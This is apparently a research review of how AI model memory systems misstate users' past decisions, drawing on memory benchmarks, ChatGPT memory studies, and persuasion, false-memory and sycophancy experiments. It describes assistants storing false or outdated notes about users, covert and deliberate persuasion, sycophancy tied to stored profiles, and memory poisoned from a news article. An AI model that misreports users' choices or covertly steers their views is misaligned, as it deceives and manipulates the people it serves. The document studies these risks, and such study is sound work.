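A passing mention is probably enough for a small effect. Ratings rose in the blind-choice experiments without anyone giving reasons, and political opinions shifted among people who only confirmed a false answer. But confirming an answer aloud takes more attention than reading half a sentence in a chat.

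As in the political experiments, asking users for their reasons could deepen the shift or expose the mistake. An open question such as "What did you decide in the end?" would be more likely to help, because a user who answers "Why did you want to go?" has to start from the false version of their choice.

It is less clear whether showing the original words would undo the shift. The rating experiment suggests that people can often recover their original answer when they learn something is wrong, but Nakamura and Kawabata found that liking can persist after an explanation. Timing may matter too. In the political experiments, people who corrected a false answer immediately were rarely on the opposite side a week later. A user who sees the original conversation only months later may have thought of several reasons for going, which could still seem good after the user reads that they had decided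 to stay.

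## How AI assistants come to misstate what users chose

An assistant can misreport a decision because its notes are wrong or because it misreads accurate notes. Tests with simulated users find both kinds of error, often at high rates. A study of real ChatGPT memories found that most of them matched what users had said, but it did not examine what ChatGPT later told people.

Most memory systems work in roughly the same way. They extract whatever seems worth keeping from a conversation, compress it into a short note, and update older notes that no longer hold. When the user comes back, the system retrieves the notes that seem relevant and gives them to the model, which restates them in its reply. In the job example, most of the evening's conversation is about the salary, the city and the language, and only one sentence, near the end, is about the user's decision to stay.

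### From conversation to note

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these steps separately in *HaluMem*. They used language models to write about 30,000 exchanges between an assistant and 20 invented users, and listed almost 15,000 facts for memory systems to pick up. They then ran six memory systems that developers can add to their own assistants, and used GPT-4o to judge the results. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes MemOS, the system that scored best.

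| System | Real facts stored | Assistant's false remarks stored | Changes recorded correctly | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memobase | 15% | 19% | 5% | 35% | 30% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 48% | 16% | 54% | 22% |
| Mem0 | 43% | 43% | 26% | 53% | 19% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43% | 44% | 25% | 55% | 19% |
| Zep | not tested | not tested | 47% | 55% | 22% |
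| MemOS | 74% | 55% | 62% | 67% | 15% |

The most common failure in extraction was leaving things out. All the systems except MemOS stored fewer than half of the facts they should have, though they did better with important ones. Mem0 stored only 3% in a longer version of the test that mixed in general-knowledge and maths questions. If a system misses the sentence about staying, its notes may still mention the salary and the city, and a reply based on them would make the user sound keen to go.

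Extraction can also reverse a preference. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their earlier dislike. The assistant replies that the user has overcome a dislike of parrots, but the system stores "Dislikes parrots". The conversation included both the old preference and the new one, and the system kept the old one. It could make the same mistake with "I was tempted to go, but I'm staying" by storing the temptation instead of the decision.

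The false remarks in the table are untrue things that the assistant said about the user and the user didn't object to. Most systems stored these about as often as they stored real facts. So if an assistant wrongly says "you were leaning towards going" and the user doesn't object, the system may save that as new information about the user. People often stay silent when they disagree, as the experiments on covert detection indicate, but these systems often treat silence as agreement. A system may also store a mistake that the user has corrected. In another example, the assistant mentions the user's friends Linda and Mark, the user replies about Linda and Joseph, and the system stores Mark.

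Real conversations also contain some notes of this kind. *RealCompanion* (2026) is a benchmark built from people's chats with an AI companion that had its own memory. Excluding questions about what the companion itself had said, 24 of 339 test items relied entirely on the companion's messages for a fact about the user. The share was 17% for events in the user's life and 2% for lasting facts, such as profile details. A decision about a job is more like an event than a lasting fact. Some of these facts may still be true, because the companion could have been repeating something the user had told it.

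A system can also attribute a choice to the wrong person. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a restaurant for a colleague who doesn't eat meat. The system records that the user is strictly vegetarian, and three weeks later the assistant refuses to suggest a steakhouse for the user's birthday. Similarly, if a user asks for advice about a friend's plan to emigrate, the system could record that the user wants to emigrate.

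Other notes turn a passing remark into a fixed trait. *MemGuard* (2026) gives "User has anxiety disorder" as an example of a note that goes far beyond what the user said. An assistant that tells someone "you've always been drawn to living abroad" might be relying on one evening when they were curious about it.

Compression makes this worse, because a short note has little room for qualifications. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 compress eight notes into 25 words. One note contained a claim with a qualification in brackets, such as "(unconfirmed)". The compressed version kept the claim with its qualification 21% of the time, stated it as plain fact 28% of the time, and otherwise dropped the claim. More than half of the surviving claims had therefore lost their qualification. A product would probably allow more than 25 words. But *FACTWASH* (2026), by the same researcher,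 notes that ordinary accuracy checks miss this kind of error, because the claim itself is still correct. For example, "I'm half tempted to go" could become "User is tempted to work abroad", and a checker might well accept it.

### When the user changes their mind

If the system made its note during the half hour when going looked attractive, it has to replace that note once the user decides to stay. Five of the six systems tested in HaluMem recorded fewer than half of such changes correctly. They wrote down a wrong change in about 1% of cases or less. Nearly all the failures were missed changes, often because the system had never stored the original fact and so had nothing to update.

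The user may also decide outside the chat, for example by closing it undecided and turning the job down by phone the next morning. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested a similar case on two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem. In the test conversations, someone mentioned that a colleague had become an administrator on a computer system, and the colleague later lost that role. When the same conversation mentioned the loss, both products updated their notes. When the loss happened outside the conversation, both kept the old fact in all four test conversations, without marking it as possibly out of date. No system can record a decision it has no information about, but when a note presents an old inclination as a settled fact, the assistant has no reason to ask what happened next.

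A complete record doesn't solve the problem either. *HORIZONBENCH* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 models the full conversation histories of simulated users, each covering six months and about 4,300 turns. The models had to choose which of five replies best suited the user's current preferences. In 59% of the questions, events in the user's life had changed the relevant preference, but the user never said so. One user, for example, wanted comforting stories after a breakup. Then her restaurant burned down, she won an award and she ran for city council, after which she was supposed to prefer step-by-step plans.

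The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and most models did no better than the 20% expected from guessing. When models were wrong about a preference that had changed, they picked the outdated option 38% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if their errors were random. Shorter histories did not reduce this share, which was 48% when models had about two weeks or less to look back over.

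These scores probably make the models look worse than they are. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without seeing the history, which favours questions whose correct answer looks unlikely. When they relaxed this rule, average accuracy rose from 27% to 39%. The right answer was also debatable. For example, a woman running for city council might still want stories, and the majority answer of human annotators was correct only 56% to 64% of the time. Changed preferences were only about three percentage points harder than unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty had other causes. Models have a much easier task when a user plainly says "I'm staying", and newer models may do better on both kinds of task.

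Li and colleagues suggest that without clear cues, models fall back on whichever preference appeared earlier and more often in the history. In the job example, the user spent most of the evening talking about going and only one sentence on staying, so this tendency would push the model's errors toward going.

### From note to reply

When the user later mentions feeling restless at work, the system searches its notes. The note about the attractive salary and the note about staying are both relevant, but the search may return only one. *MemTrace* (2026), which traced wrong answers back to their causes, found frequent retrieval failures in several systems, partly because they passed on only the ten highest-ranked notes. Every system also gave some wrong answers after retrieving the right notes.

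Retrieval can also bring up another person's choice. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) put facts from ten conversations into one store, where some speakers shared a name. For questions about these speakers, 54% of the prompts sent to the model contained a fact from someone else's conversation. Filtering by who took part in the conversation reduced this to 30%. Consumer assistants normally keep each account's notes separate, so the risk is probably greater when a family shares an account or a user knows two people with the same name.

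By the end of this process, the systems in HaluMem gave false answers to between 15% and 30% of questions. Of these figures, this is the closest to a rate of misreports, but it can't be applied directly to real assistants. Almost half of the questions were traps that asked about something the user had never mentioned or contained a false premise, though the systems handled those comparatively well. GPT-4o wrote all the answers, and better models now exist. Users also don't usually quiz an assistant about their own lives, so they are more likely to encounter a misreport in passing, in a reply about something else.

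### Errors that stay in memory

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, followed a single error over the next twelve turns of a simulated conversation. They compared four versions of each conversation, in which the error entered the assistant's memory, influenced the simulated user's next question, did both, or did neither. They used two small open models and kept only cases in which the error had reached memory, about 120 for each model.

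When the error entered by both routes, it appeared in the next ordinary reply 58 percentage points more often than in the clean version for one model, and 64 points more often for the other. After twelve turns, the gaps had shrunk to 4 and 7 points. But the error often remained in memory after it stopped appearing in ordinary replies, and a direct question could still bring it out. A wrong note about the job might therefore have no effect while the user asks for recipes or spreadsheet help, then resurface when they ask, "What did I decide about that offer?" This is an extrapolation, since twelve turns is a short time.

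Errors gradually faded when the system rewrote its whole memory after every turn, but stayed when it stored each exchange as a separate entry. False decisions generally faded sooner or less steadily than false preferences, which lasted longest in one of the two models. These differences are uncertain because each type started with only 24 conversations.

Errors that had entered memory also lasted longer than errors that had only changed the user's next question. In a repair test on one of the models, correcting the memory after a few turns removed 70% of the remaining effect, correcting only the conversation removed 28%, and correcting both removed 98%. An assistant that corrects its memory but can still draw on the earlier conversation could repeat the mistake.

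### What ChatGPT stored about 80 users

Simulated conversations contain far more changes of mind and planted errors than real ones. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations donated by 80 ChatGPT users in the United States and Europe and found 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the users.

ChatGPT created 96% of these entries without an explicit request from the user. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", so they may have missed some that users phrased differently. Even so, the result conflicts with OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, which describes saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". Someone who relies on that description would not expect ChatGPT to save a note about a decision unless they asked it to.

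About half of the entries contained psychological information. Of those, 73% recorded a desire, which includes preferences and goals, and only 14% recorded an emotion. An entry about the evening with the job offer might therefore be more likely to record the user's interest in living abroad than the anxiety that led them to decline.

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of memories were "directly grounded" in what users had said. This figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appeared in the user's history, so it doesn't mean that 16% of memories were ungrounded. Many of the unmatched words are harmless. An entry that starts "The user is preparing for" may contain several words the user never typed. An entry can also be false even if most of its words match. "User decided to go" and "User decided not to go" differ by one word, so a reversed decision would score almost as well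 as a correct one.

A better guide is a separate test in which GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history.

| GPT-4o's judgement | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| The user said it directly, or the entry paraphrases it | 77% |
| A logical inference | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

The weaker categories contain some true entries. GPT-4o could not see uploaded files, so it marked a user's name as unsupported when the name probably came from an attached document. Other entries went beyond what the user had said. Someone who asked for "bands like Nirvana" got the entry "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true but still a guess. Another user wanted a more interesting occupation for someone, apparently a fictional character, and ChatGPT recorded a specific job that was not in the request. If the user never approved that job, the entry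 presents the assistant's choice as settled.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) also shows that a weakly supported memory is not necessarily false. When the messages cited for a memory were not enough to support it, the wider history did so in nearly 60% of cases. The history contradicted relatively few memories.

The history given to GPT-4o included earlier memories, so an entry that repeated an old mistake could have looked well supported. This probably did not matter much, because the average rating was only slightly lower (4.11 instead of 4.25 out of 5) when GPT-4o was given just the user's messages from the same conversation. A more important limit is that the test compared each entry only with what the user had already said. An entry such as "User is considering a job abroad" could be faithful when it was written but out of date a few hours later.

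### How ChatGPT's memory works in 2026

The entries in that study came from ChatGPT's saved memories, which ChatGPT wrote one at a time during conversations. OpenAI says these memories relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, and tended to become outdated and eventually incorrect. In April 2025, OpenAI added the first version of dreaming, the background process that draws on past chats.

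A new version of ChatGPT's memory followed in June 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, reports that it can update memories as time passes and that it went first to paying users in the United States. If it works as intended, ChatGPT's memory should more often reflect that a user who was planning to move has stayed. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own test scores.

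| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Long-term accuracy | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These improvements are large, but at least a quarter of cases are still wrong on two of the three measures. The figures do not distinguish forgetting a preference from stating a false one, and only the second is a misreport.

The new design may also make errors harder to trace. A saved memory was a single sentence with a single origin, although memories were not linked to specific conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. An error that comes from dreaming may have no single source for the user to check. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* lists five places where the same information can be stored, from the memory summary to connected apps. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. If Xiao and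 colleagues' repair test is a guide, correcting an error in only one place may leave part of it behind. Users have other controls, which matter more for prevention.

Dash and colleagues studied only ChatGPT, though they note that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude also have memory features. The rates they found may not apply to products that extract and update notes differently.

### Four kinds of misstatement

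An assistant could make the user sound keen on the job abroad for several reasons, and the user usually couldn't tell which one applied.

| Kind | How it could happen with the job offer | Which way it leans |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | The system confuses the user with a friend who wanted to go | No consistent direction |
| Outdated record | The note dates from before the user decided | Towards what the user wanted earlier |
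| Selective but true reminder | The assistant says "you loved the city" and leaves out the decision | Towards whatever the system tends to keep |
| Deliberate distortion | Someone who gains if the user moves arranges the reminder | Towards what that person wants |

The direction of the errors matters because errors that consistently lean one way would add up over many decisions, while random errors, which misreport some refusals as interest and some interest as refusals, would roughly cancel out.

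Random errors occur in real products, but their rate is unclear. GPT-4o judged 4% of ChatGPT entries unsupported, but some of those are true. Zhang and colleagues used 1,079 candidate memories that users had reviewed themselves, mainly for chatbots serving people in China. They classified 108 of these (10%) as false. Users know things about themselves that a judge reading the chat cannot, which could explain part of the gap, but the two collections also differ in many other ways. Some errors that look random may be biased in one direction. If systems give more weight to whatever users discuss most, they will tend to overstate interest in options that users discuss at length and then reject.

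OpenAI says its own saved memories go out of date, which is good evidence that this happens. Zhang and colleagues classified only 17 of the 1,079 memories (1.6%) as stale, but a memory that is accurate when a user reviews it can become stale later. Outdated records would mostly pull users back towards earlier preferences. For someone who has changed their mind, that could slow a change in values rather than cause one.

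An assistant that keeps notes will unavoidably remind users of some things and not others. In the conversations that Dash and colleagues analysed, fewer than one user message in ten led to a memory entry. OpenAI's yearly recap, described in *Your Year with ChatGPT*, draws on saved memories and past chats and inevitably leaves out most of the year. A reminder such as "you loved the city" is not strictly a misreport, because it is true and does not say what the user decided, but it could still have an effect. In the experiment in Singapore, even correct reminders of a choice strengthened people's preferences for a while, so an assistant that recalled only the attractions of moving might make moving more appealing without stating anything false. Memory can also influence users in a separate way, by making an assistant agree with them more readily.

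None of these studies looked for deliberate distortion by the companies that run assistants, so they don't show whether it happens. In the *Remembered as Brief* test, models saved a line from a news article as the user's own preference. This shows that an outsider could plant a false record, but the test was not a case from a deployed product. A single misreport would reveal little about intent, because misreports also happen by accident. Investigators would need many misreports that favoured someone's interests, such as an assistant telling users that they had wanted to keep subscriptions they had cancelled. Even then, developers might have trained the assistant to increase sales without anyone deciding that it should misstate what users chose.

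## What experiments with AI show about influence on users' views

AI assistants do sometimes misstate what users chose, but in no known experiment has an assistant done so and researchers then measured what the user preferred. Some studies cover part of this sequence. Wu had people explain a preference for AI responses they had rejected, but did not measure whether they later liked those responses more. In the 2025 study *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, people rated several options from 1 to 10, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. But the researchers did not give the agent the first ratings, so it could not misreport them.

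The rest of the evidence is indirect and comes from experiments in which an AI made false claims about other things, argued for a position, or supplied words for people to use.

### False statements about what people value

The closest thing to a direct test is an older study, *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Chan, Doyle and colleagues, 2020). The researchers told participants what an AI had supposedly concluded about their values, but had actually picked the statement at random. Participants had to decide whether a donor kidney should go to a patient who would live longer with the transplant or to one who had more children to support.

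In the first experiment, 91 people made ten of these decisions. They then read that, according to an AI model, they cared a lot about either patients' life expectancy or how many dependents patients had. Immediately after, they made the same ten decisions again in a different order. Their choices hardly changed, whichever statement they had read.

This resembles a misreport, because the statement was supposedly based on choices people had just made. Chan and colleagues suggest that participants had already settled on a rule during the first ten decisions. That would have been easy, since one patient in every pair had no dependents and 20 years to live. The statements were also mild. Someone can care a lot about life expectancy and still give the kidney to a parent of four, and for some participants the random statement was true. The result is therefore weak evidence of what happens when an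 assistant tells a user that they leaned towards an option they turned down.

In two more experiments, with 322 and 369 people, participants read the statement before making any kidney decisions. It now said that they cared more about one consideration than the other. The table shows how often they chose the patient with the longer life expectancy.

| Supposed source of the statement | "You care more about life expectancy" | No statement | "You care more about dependents" |
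|---|---|---|---|
| AI (second experiment) | 56% | 45% | 40% |
| AI, and asked whether they agreed (second experiment) | 56% | 45% | 49% |
| AI (third experiment) | 45% | 40% | 42% |
| Expert psychologists (third experiment) | 60% | 40% | 42% |

Only the 60% result clearly differs from its control group. Choices shifted in the expected direction both times the AI made a statement about life expectancy, but chance could explain either shift, and statements about dependents had no clear effect. The third experiment suggests that people gave more weight to psychologists than to an AI, though the word "expert" may explain this. People who use an assistant every day might also trust it more than the participants trusted an unnamed AI model in 2020. Participants made all their choices in a single session, so the experiments can't show how long any effect lasts.

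Among people told that they cared more about life expectancy, those who agreed chose the longer-lived patient 69% of the time, and those who disagreed only 19%. This gap overstates the statement's effect, because people would naturally agree with it if it was already true of them. As with false feedback about political opinions, the fair comparison counts everyone, whether or not they agreed, and it gives 56% against 45%.

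### Eight weeks of hidden argument

The best evidence on slow, unnoticed influence comes from a much more recent experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

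Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, and conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies.

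Timing probably doesn't explain the gap, although the open conversation came at the end and its effect may have had less time to fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people in the UK talked to an AI that tried to change their minds about a political issue, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. If an effect of 21 points faded at the same rate, about 8 points would remain after a month.

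The covert chatbot's effect may have been so small because it had few chances to argue. It could argue only when users brought up economic policy, which most people don't often discuss with a chatbot. If so, each hidden argument might still have had some influence. Misreports would face the same limit, since an assistant can make them only when a past decision is relevant to the conversation. But people probably mention their jobs and relationships more often than tariffs, so an assistant may have more chances to misreport past choices than the chatbot had to argue.

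This experiment is a reason to doubt that the laboratory results on false feedback apply to everyday use. Participants in those laboratory studies had to pay attention to the false answer, as people in an openly persuasive conversation have to pay attention to the argument, but a user can skim past half a sentence in a reply. If attention explains most of the difference between 1 point and 21, a misreport made in passing would have far less effect than one the user has to defend.

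However, the covert chatbot gave people reasons they could reject, whereas a misreport tells them they already hold the other position. In experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, one false report moved political opinions by about 6 points on a 100-point scale after a week. If answers on that scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a guess, this would be 0.2 standard deviations, or about six times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. This rough comparison suggests that a false statement about a person could influence them more than a hidden argument, if they notice the statement and believe it.

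What nobody has tested is a false statement about oneself that is also easy to overlook, which is what most misreports would be.

### What open persuasion can do

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute study of nearly 20,000 conversations, in which AI systems moved people's views about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Yet Tadepalli finds no evidence that AI persuasion has had an effect outside such studies. Influence through misreporting users' past choices would be even harder to spot, because it would not push large numbers of people towards the same opinion. The lack of visible cases is therefore weaker evidence against this kind of influence than against open persuasion.

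Conversations with an AI can affect what people do as well as what they say. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour. Spending decisions are closer to what a user might discuss with an assistant. In *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026), a trial with about 4,000 Americans, some participants talked with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. The assistant generally recommended cutting back. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but it largely did not change their understanding of the economy.

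The trial is relevant to whether accepting a report affects a person's later choices, but participants received the advice openly. It did not test whether people spend differently after an AI summary misdescribes what they wanted to buy.

False claims can persuade as well as true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially. People found the version that argued for the theory more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more after talking to it.

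A later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments, but in the blind-choice experiment with faces, the extra liking persisted after the explanation. Corrections may work better on beliefs about the world than on what people like.

### Chatbots and false memories

Whether people accept a misreport depends partly on their memory, and chatbots can distort people's memory of what they have seen or read. In an early study, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), 200 people took part in simulated witness interviews about a robbery. Some answered a questionnaire with misleading questions, some answered a chatbot that followed a fixed script, and some talked to a chatbot that used a language model to compose its replies.

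The generative chatbot produced false memories in 36.4% of responses, nearly three times the rate in a control group. The rate was 26.8% for the scripted chatbot and 21.6% for the questionnaire. The generative chatbot's false memories had not faded after a week (36.8%), whereas shifts in political opinions fell by about half over the same time.

The chatbot also confirmed people's mistakes, in one case by telling a participant that their answer was correct. According to the study, earlier research had found the same effect when human interviewers gave confirming feedback. A misreporting assistant could do something similar when a user half agrees with it. If the user says "I suppose I was tempted" and the assistant replies that they were, very much so, the reply seems to support the user's statement, though both come from the same wrong note.

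*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested smaller distortions. After 180 participants read an article, some received a summary or talked to a chatbot that mixed false details with true ones. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading conversation increased them more. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, participants also became less confident about details they remembered correctly. This could matter as much as the false memories, since unsure people object less often to a false report.

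Participants had read only one article, which had no personal relevance, and the researchers tested their memory straight away. A decision about where to live is much easier to remember than a detail from an article, at least at first. Most people also think they know their own decisions best, whereas a witness has no reason to think they know more about the robbery than the police do. These experiments are good evidence that a conversation can make people accept false details, but much weaker evidence that it can make them accept a false account of their own decisions.

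People lose track of what they contributed to a conversation with an AI. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that people who had developed ideas with and without AI were worse at remembering where an idea came from if AI had played any part in it. The odds of naming the source correctly were 95% lower when the AI suggested the idea and the person elaborated it, and 86% lower when the person had the idea and the AI elaborated it.

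Those figures refer to odds, not probabilities. Suppose people got the source right 90% of the time without AI, which is odds of nine to one. Odds 95% lower would mean getting it right about 31% of the time, and odds 86% lower would mean about 56%.

This may be the most relevant of the memory results. A user who spends an evening discussing a job with an assistant hears many arguments for going, and the assistant may have thought of most of them. Months later, the user could remember the arguments but not who made them. If the assistant then said, "You were leaning towards going," that would seem right, because the user would remember good reasons for going and mistake them for their own.

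### Writing with an AI's words

An assistant can also put a false account of the user into text that the user then sends in their own name. For example, if the assistant has wrongly noted that the user wants to live abroad, it might draft a reply to a recruiter that begins "I've been thinking about working abroad for some time".

*Reactive Writers* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which biased writing suggestions changed the opinions people expressed in writing and the attitudes they reported afterwards. In other experiments, suggestions changed how people wrote about themselves. To find out why, the researchers studied how people use suggestions that appear at the cursor, and analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions. They found that writers stop searching their own memory for ideas and start judging and developing the AI's suggestions.

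Like people who explain a choice they never made, these writers may persuade themselves. The logs show how suggestions end up in a text. This evidence bears on whether attitudes shift, but it doesn't show how long a shift lasts.

People judge text that describes them and sometimes correct it. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), participants wrote about their own situations, then read AI rewrites that put what they had written in more constructive terms. Their ratings of how true the text was to their current self fell by an average of 1.29 points on a five-point scale. Many toned down wording that was too assertive or too positive. But the rewrites tended to feel closer to the person they wanted to become.

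These participants knew that an AI had changed their words, and the researchers asked them whether the result felt authentic, so they had a better chance to object than someone skimming a draft email. Their reaction suggests that users would find a flattering error harder to resist than an unflattering one. A user who thinks they are too cautious might welcome a false report that they nearly moved abroad.

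### Does memory make an assistant more persuasive?

Users might believe an assistant more readily if it remembers them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Tailored to you*. The 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, and another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire. The control group's chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next.

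People in the first two groups felt that the chatbot knew them, but otherwise memory made little difference. Over the week, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and came to see it as more competent. Those whose chatbot had a memory or a profile were at first less inclined to follow its advice. The instructions for personalising replies may have caused this, since the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember on the first day.

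On the last day, participants got suggestions from the AI for unusual ways to use a household object. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions than the control group did (*d* = 0.17), but no more of the impossible ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison or corrected it for the number of tests they ran, so the difference may be a fluke. If the effect is real, memory makes people less critical of plausible claims, such as "You were leaning towards going", without making them believe absurd ones.

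The memories in this experiment were as accurate as the summaries allowed, and nobody falsified them. The study therefore tested whether users trust an assistant more when it remembers them, and found that five days of memory added little. Akbulut and colleagues designed it to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

### How a stored profile affects what the assistant says

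An assistant's memory of a user seems to change the assistant more than the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) at MIT and Penn State collected two weeks of everyday conversations between 38 students and a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini. Each student sent an average of 90 messages. The researchers then had five models answer new questions without this material, with the full conversations, or with a short profile drawn from them.

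The questions came from ten posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in each case the forum's users had decided that the person did. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched those of the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no information about the user | Change with full conversations | Change with a stored profile |
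|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no clear change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile mattered more than the profile's contents. Unrelated conversations with no information about the user also made three of the models more agreeable. MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports Jain's view that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. GPT-5.1, the newest model in the test, did not become more agreeable at all, so developers may be able to fix this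 problem.

An assistant's tendency to agree isn't necessarily bad for a user whose decision it has misreported, because it will probably accept a correction such as "no, I decided to stay". The danger is greater when the user says nothing, because the assistant then has only its notes to rely on.

In the other half of the study, which is more relevant to that case, students compared explanations of political topics that a model had written with and without access to their conversations. They rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. On average, access to the conversations made no difference. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations matched the student's views better, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

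Models can adjust what they say to fit their inferences about a user. If an inference is wrong, they will probably adjust towards the wrong view. For example, a user whose profile wrongly lists a wish to live abroad might ask a neutral question about pensions and get an answer that dwells on how to transfer one to another country. Each answer like this would make the idea of moving a little more familiar, and the assistant could add any reply to its notes as further evidence of interest.

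Jain and colleagues did not test this loop. They generated the answers after the two weeks and did not measure whether anyone's views had changed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives models profiles that either match the user or don't, which is the right comparison for measuring how a wrong profile affects an assistant's answers. But its users are simulated, so it can't show how those answers affect people.

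Some evidence suggests that a doubtful stored note can narrow what an assistant tells a user. In *Remembered as Brief*, a simulated user who was organising a garage or planning a dinner mentioned that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers. Five models stored a note based on this remark in 78% to 100% of conversations. Stored preferences of this kind, including ones the user had never stated, led models to leave out information that mattered to a decision. The researchers also counted how often, in 20 scenarios about choices, models with a stored preference for short answers picked an option without explaining the trade-off. A user who hears only one side of a decision is less likely to notice that the assistant has misjudged which side they favoured.

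An assistant can also agree with a user and misreport what they said in the same reply. Bensen (2026), in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, describes a coding session in which he told a model that he would return to a software framework later but needed to get away from it that day. The model replied "That's the right call today" but then listed returning to the framework later among the things to avoid, reversing half of his decision. When Bensen showed the exchange to models from ten families, none spotted the reversal without help. This is one case from the researcher's own work, but it illustrates how such errors can be easy to miss, because people have little reason to check a reply that seems to agree with them.

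It is less certain that agreement would strengthen a view. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's opinions on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their opinions for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no sign that an AI could make them more confident. If that also holds for personal decisions, an assistant that endorsed an interest the user did not have might not create a firm wish to move, but it could still leave the user less sure about having stayed.

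## How single false reports could add up to a change in values

A single false report like those in Strandberg and colleagues' political experiments won't change anyone's values, especially since much of its effect fades within a week. But an assistant can repeat its mistakes, and the next false report might come before the effect of the last one has worn off.

### If the reports keep coming

Suppose each false report shifts an attitude by *d* points, and a share *r* of the total shift is left when the next report arrives. If *x* is the total shift just after a report, then

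*x* (new) = *d* + *r* × *x* (old)

The further the attitude has moved, the more it slips back each week. The total shift therefore levels off at *d* / (1 − *r*), where the weekly loss equals the weekly gain.

In the first political experiment, *d* was 12.8 and 36% of the shift remained after a week. In the second, *d* was 12.1 and 60% remained. The table shows what one false report a week, always in the same direction, would do at those rates.

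| | First experiment: just after a report | Just before the next | Second experiment: just after a report | Just before the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 12.8 | 4.6 | 12.1 | 7.3 |
| Report 2 | 17.4 | 6.3 | 19.4 | 11.7 |
| Report 3 | 19.1 | 6.9 | 23.8 | 14.4 |
| Eventually | 20.0 | 7.2 | 30.5 | 18.4 |

This calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast, because Strandberg and colleagues did not test repeated reports. It assumes that shifts fade at a steady rate and that people believe the tenth report as readily as the first.

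The steady fading assumed here is a guess, because the researchers measured opinions only twice after the false report. If half a point of each shift never faded, a year of weekly reports would add another 26 points. Almost nothing would build up if the reports came every four weeks, because the shift remaining just before the next report would be 0.2 points at the first experiment's rate of fading and about 2 at the second's. Few people discuss the same decision with an assistant every week, although several decisions might relate to the same attitude.

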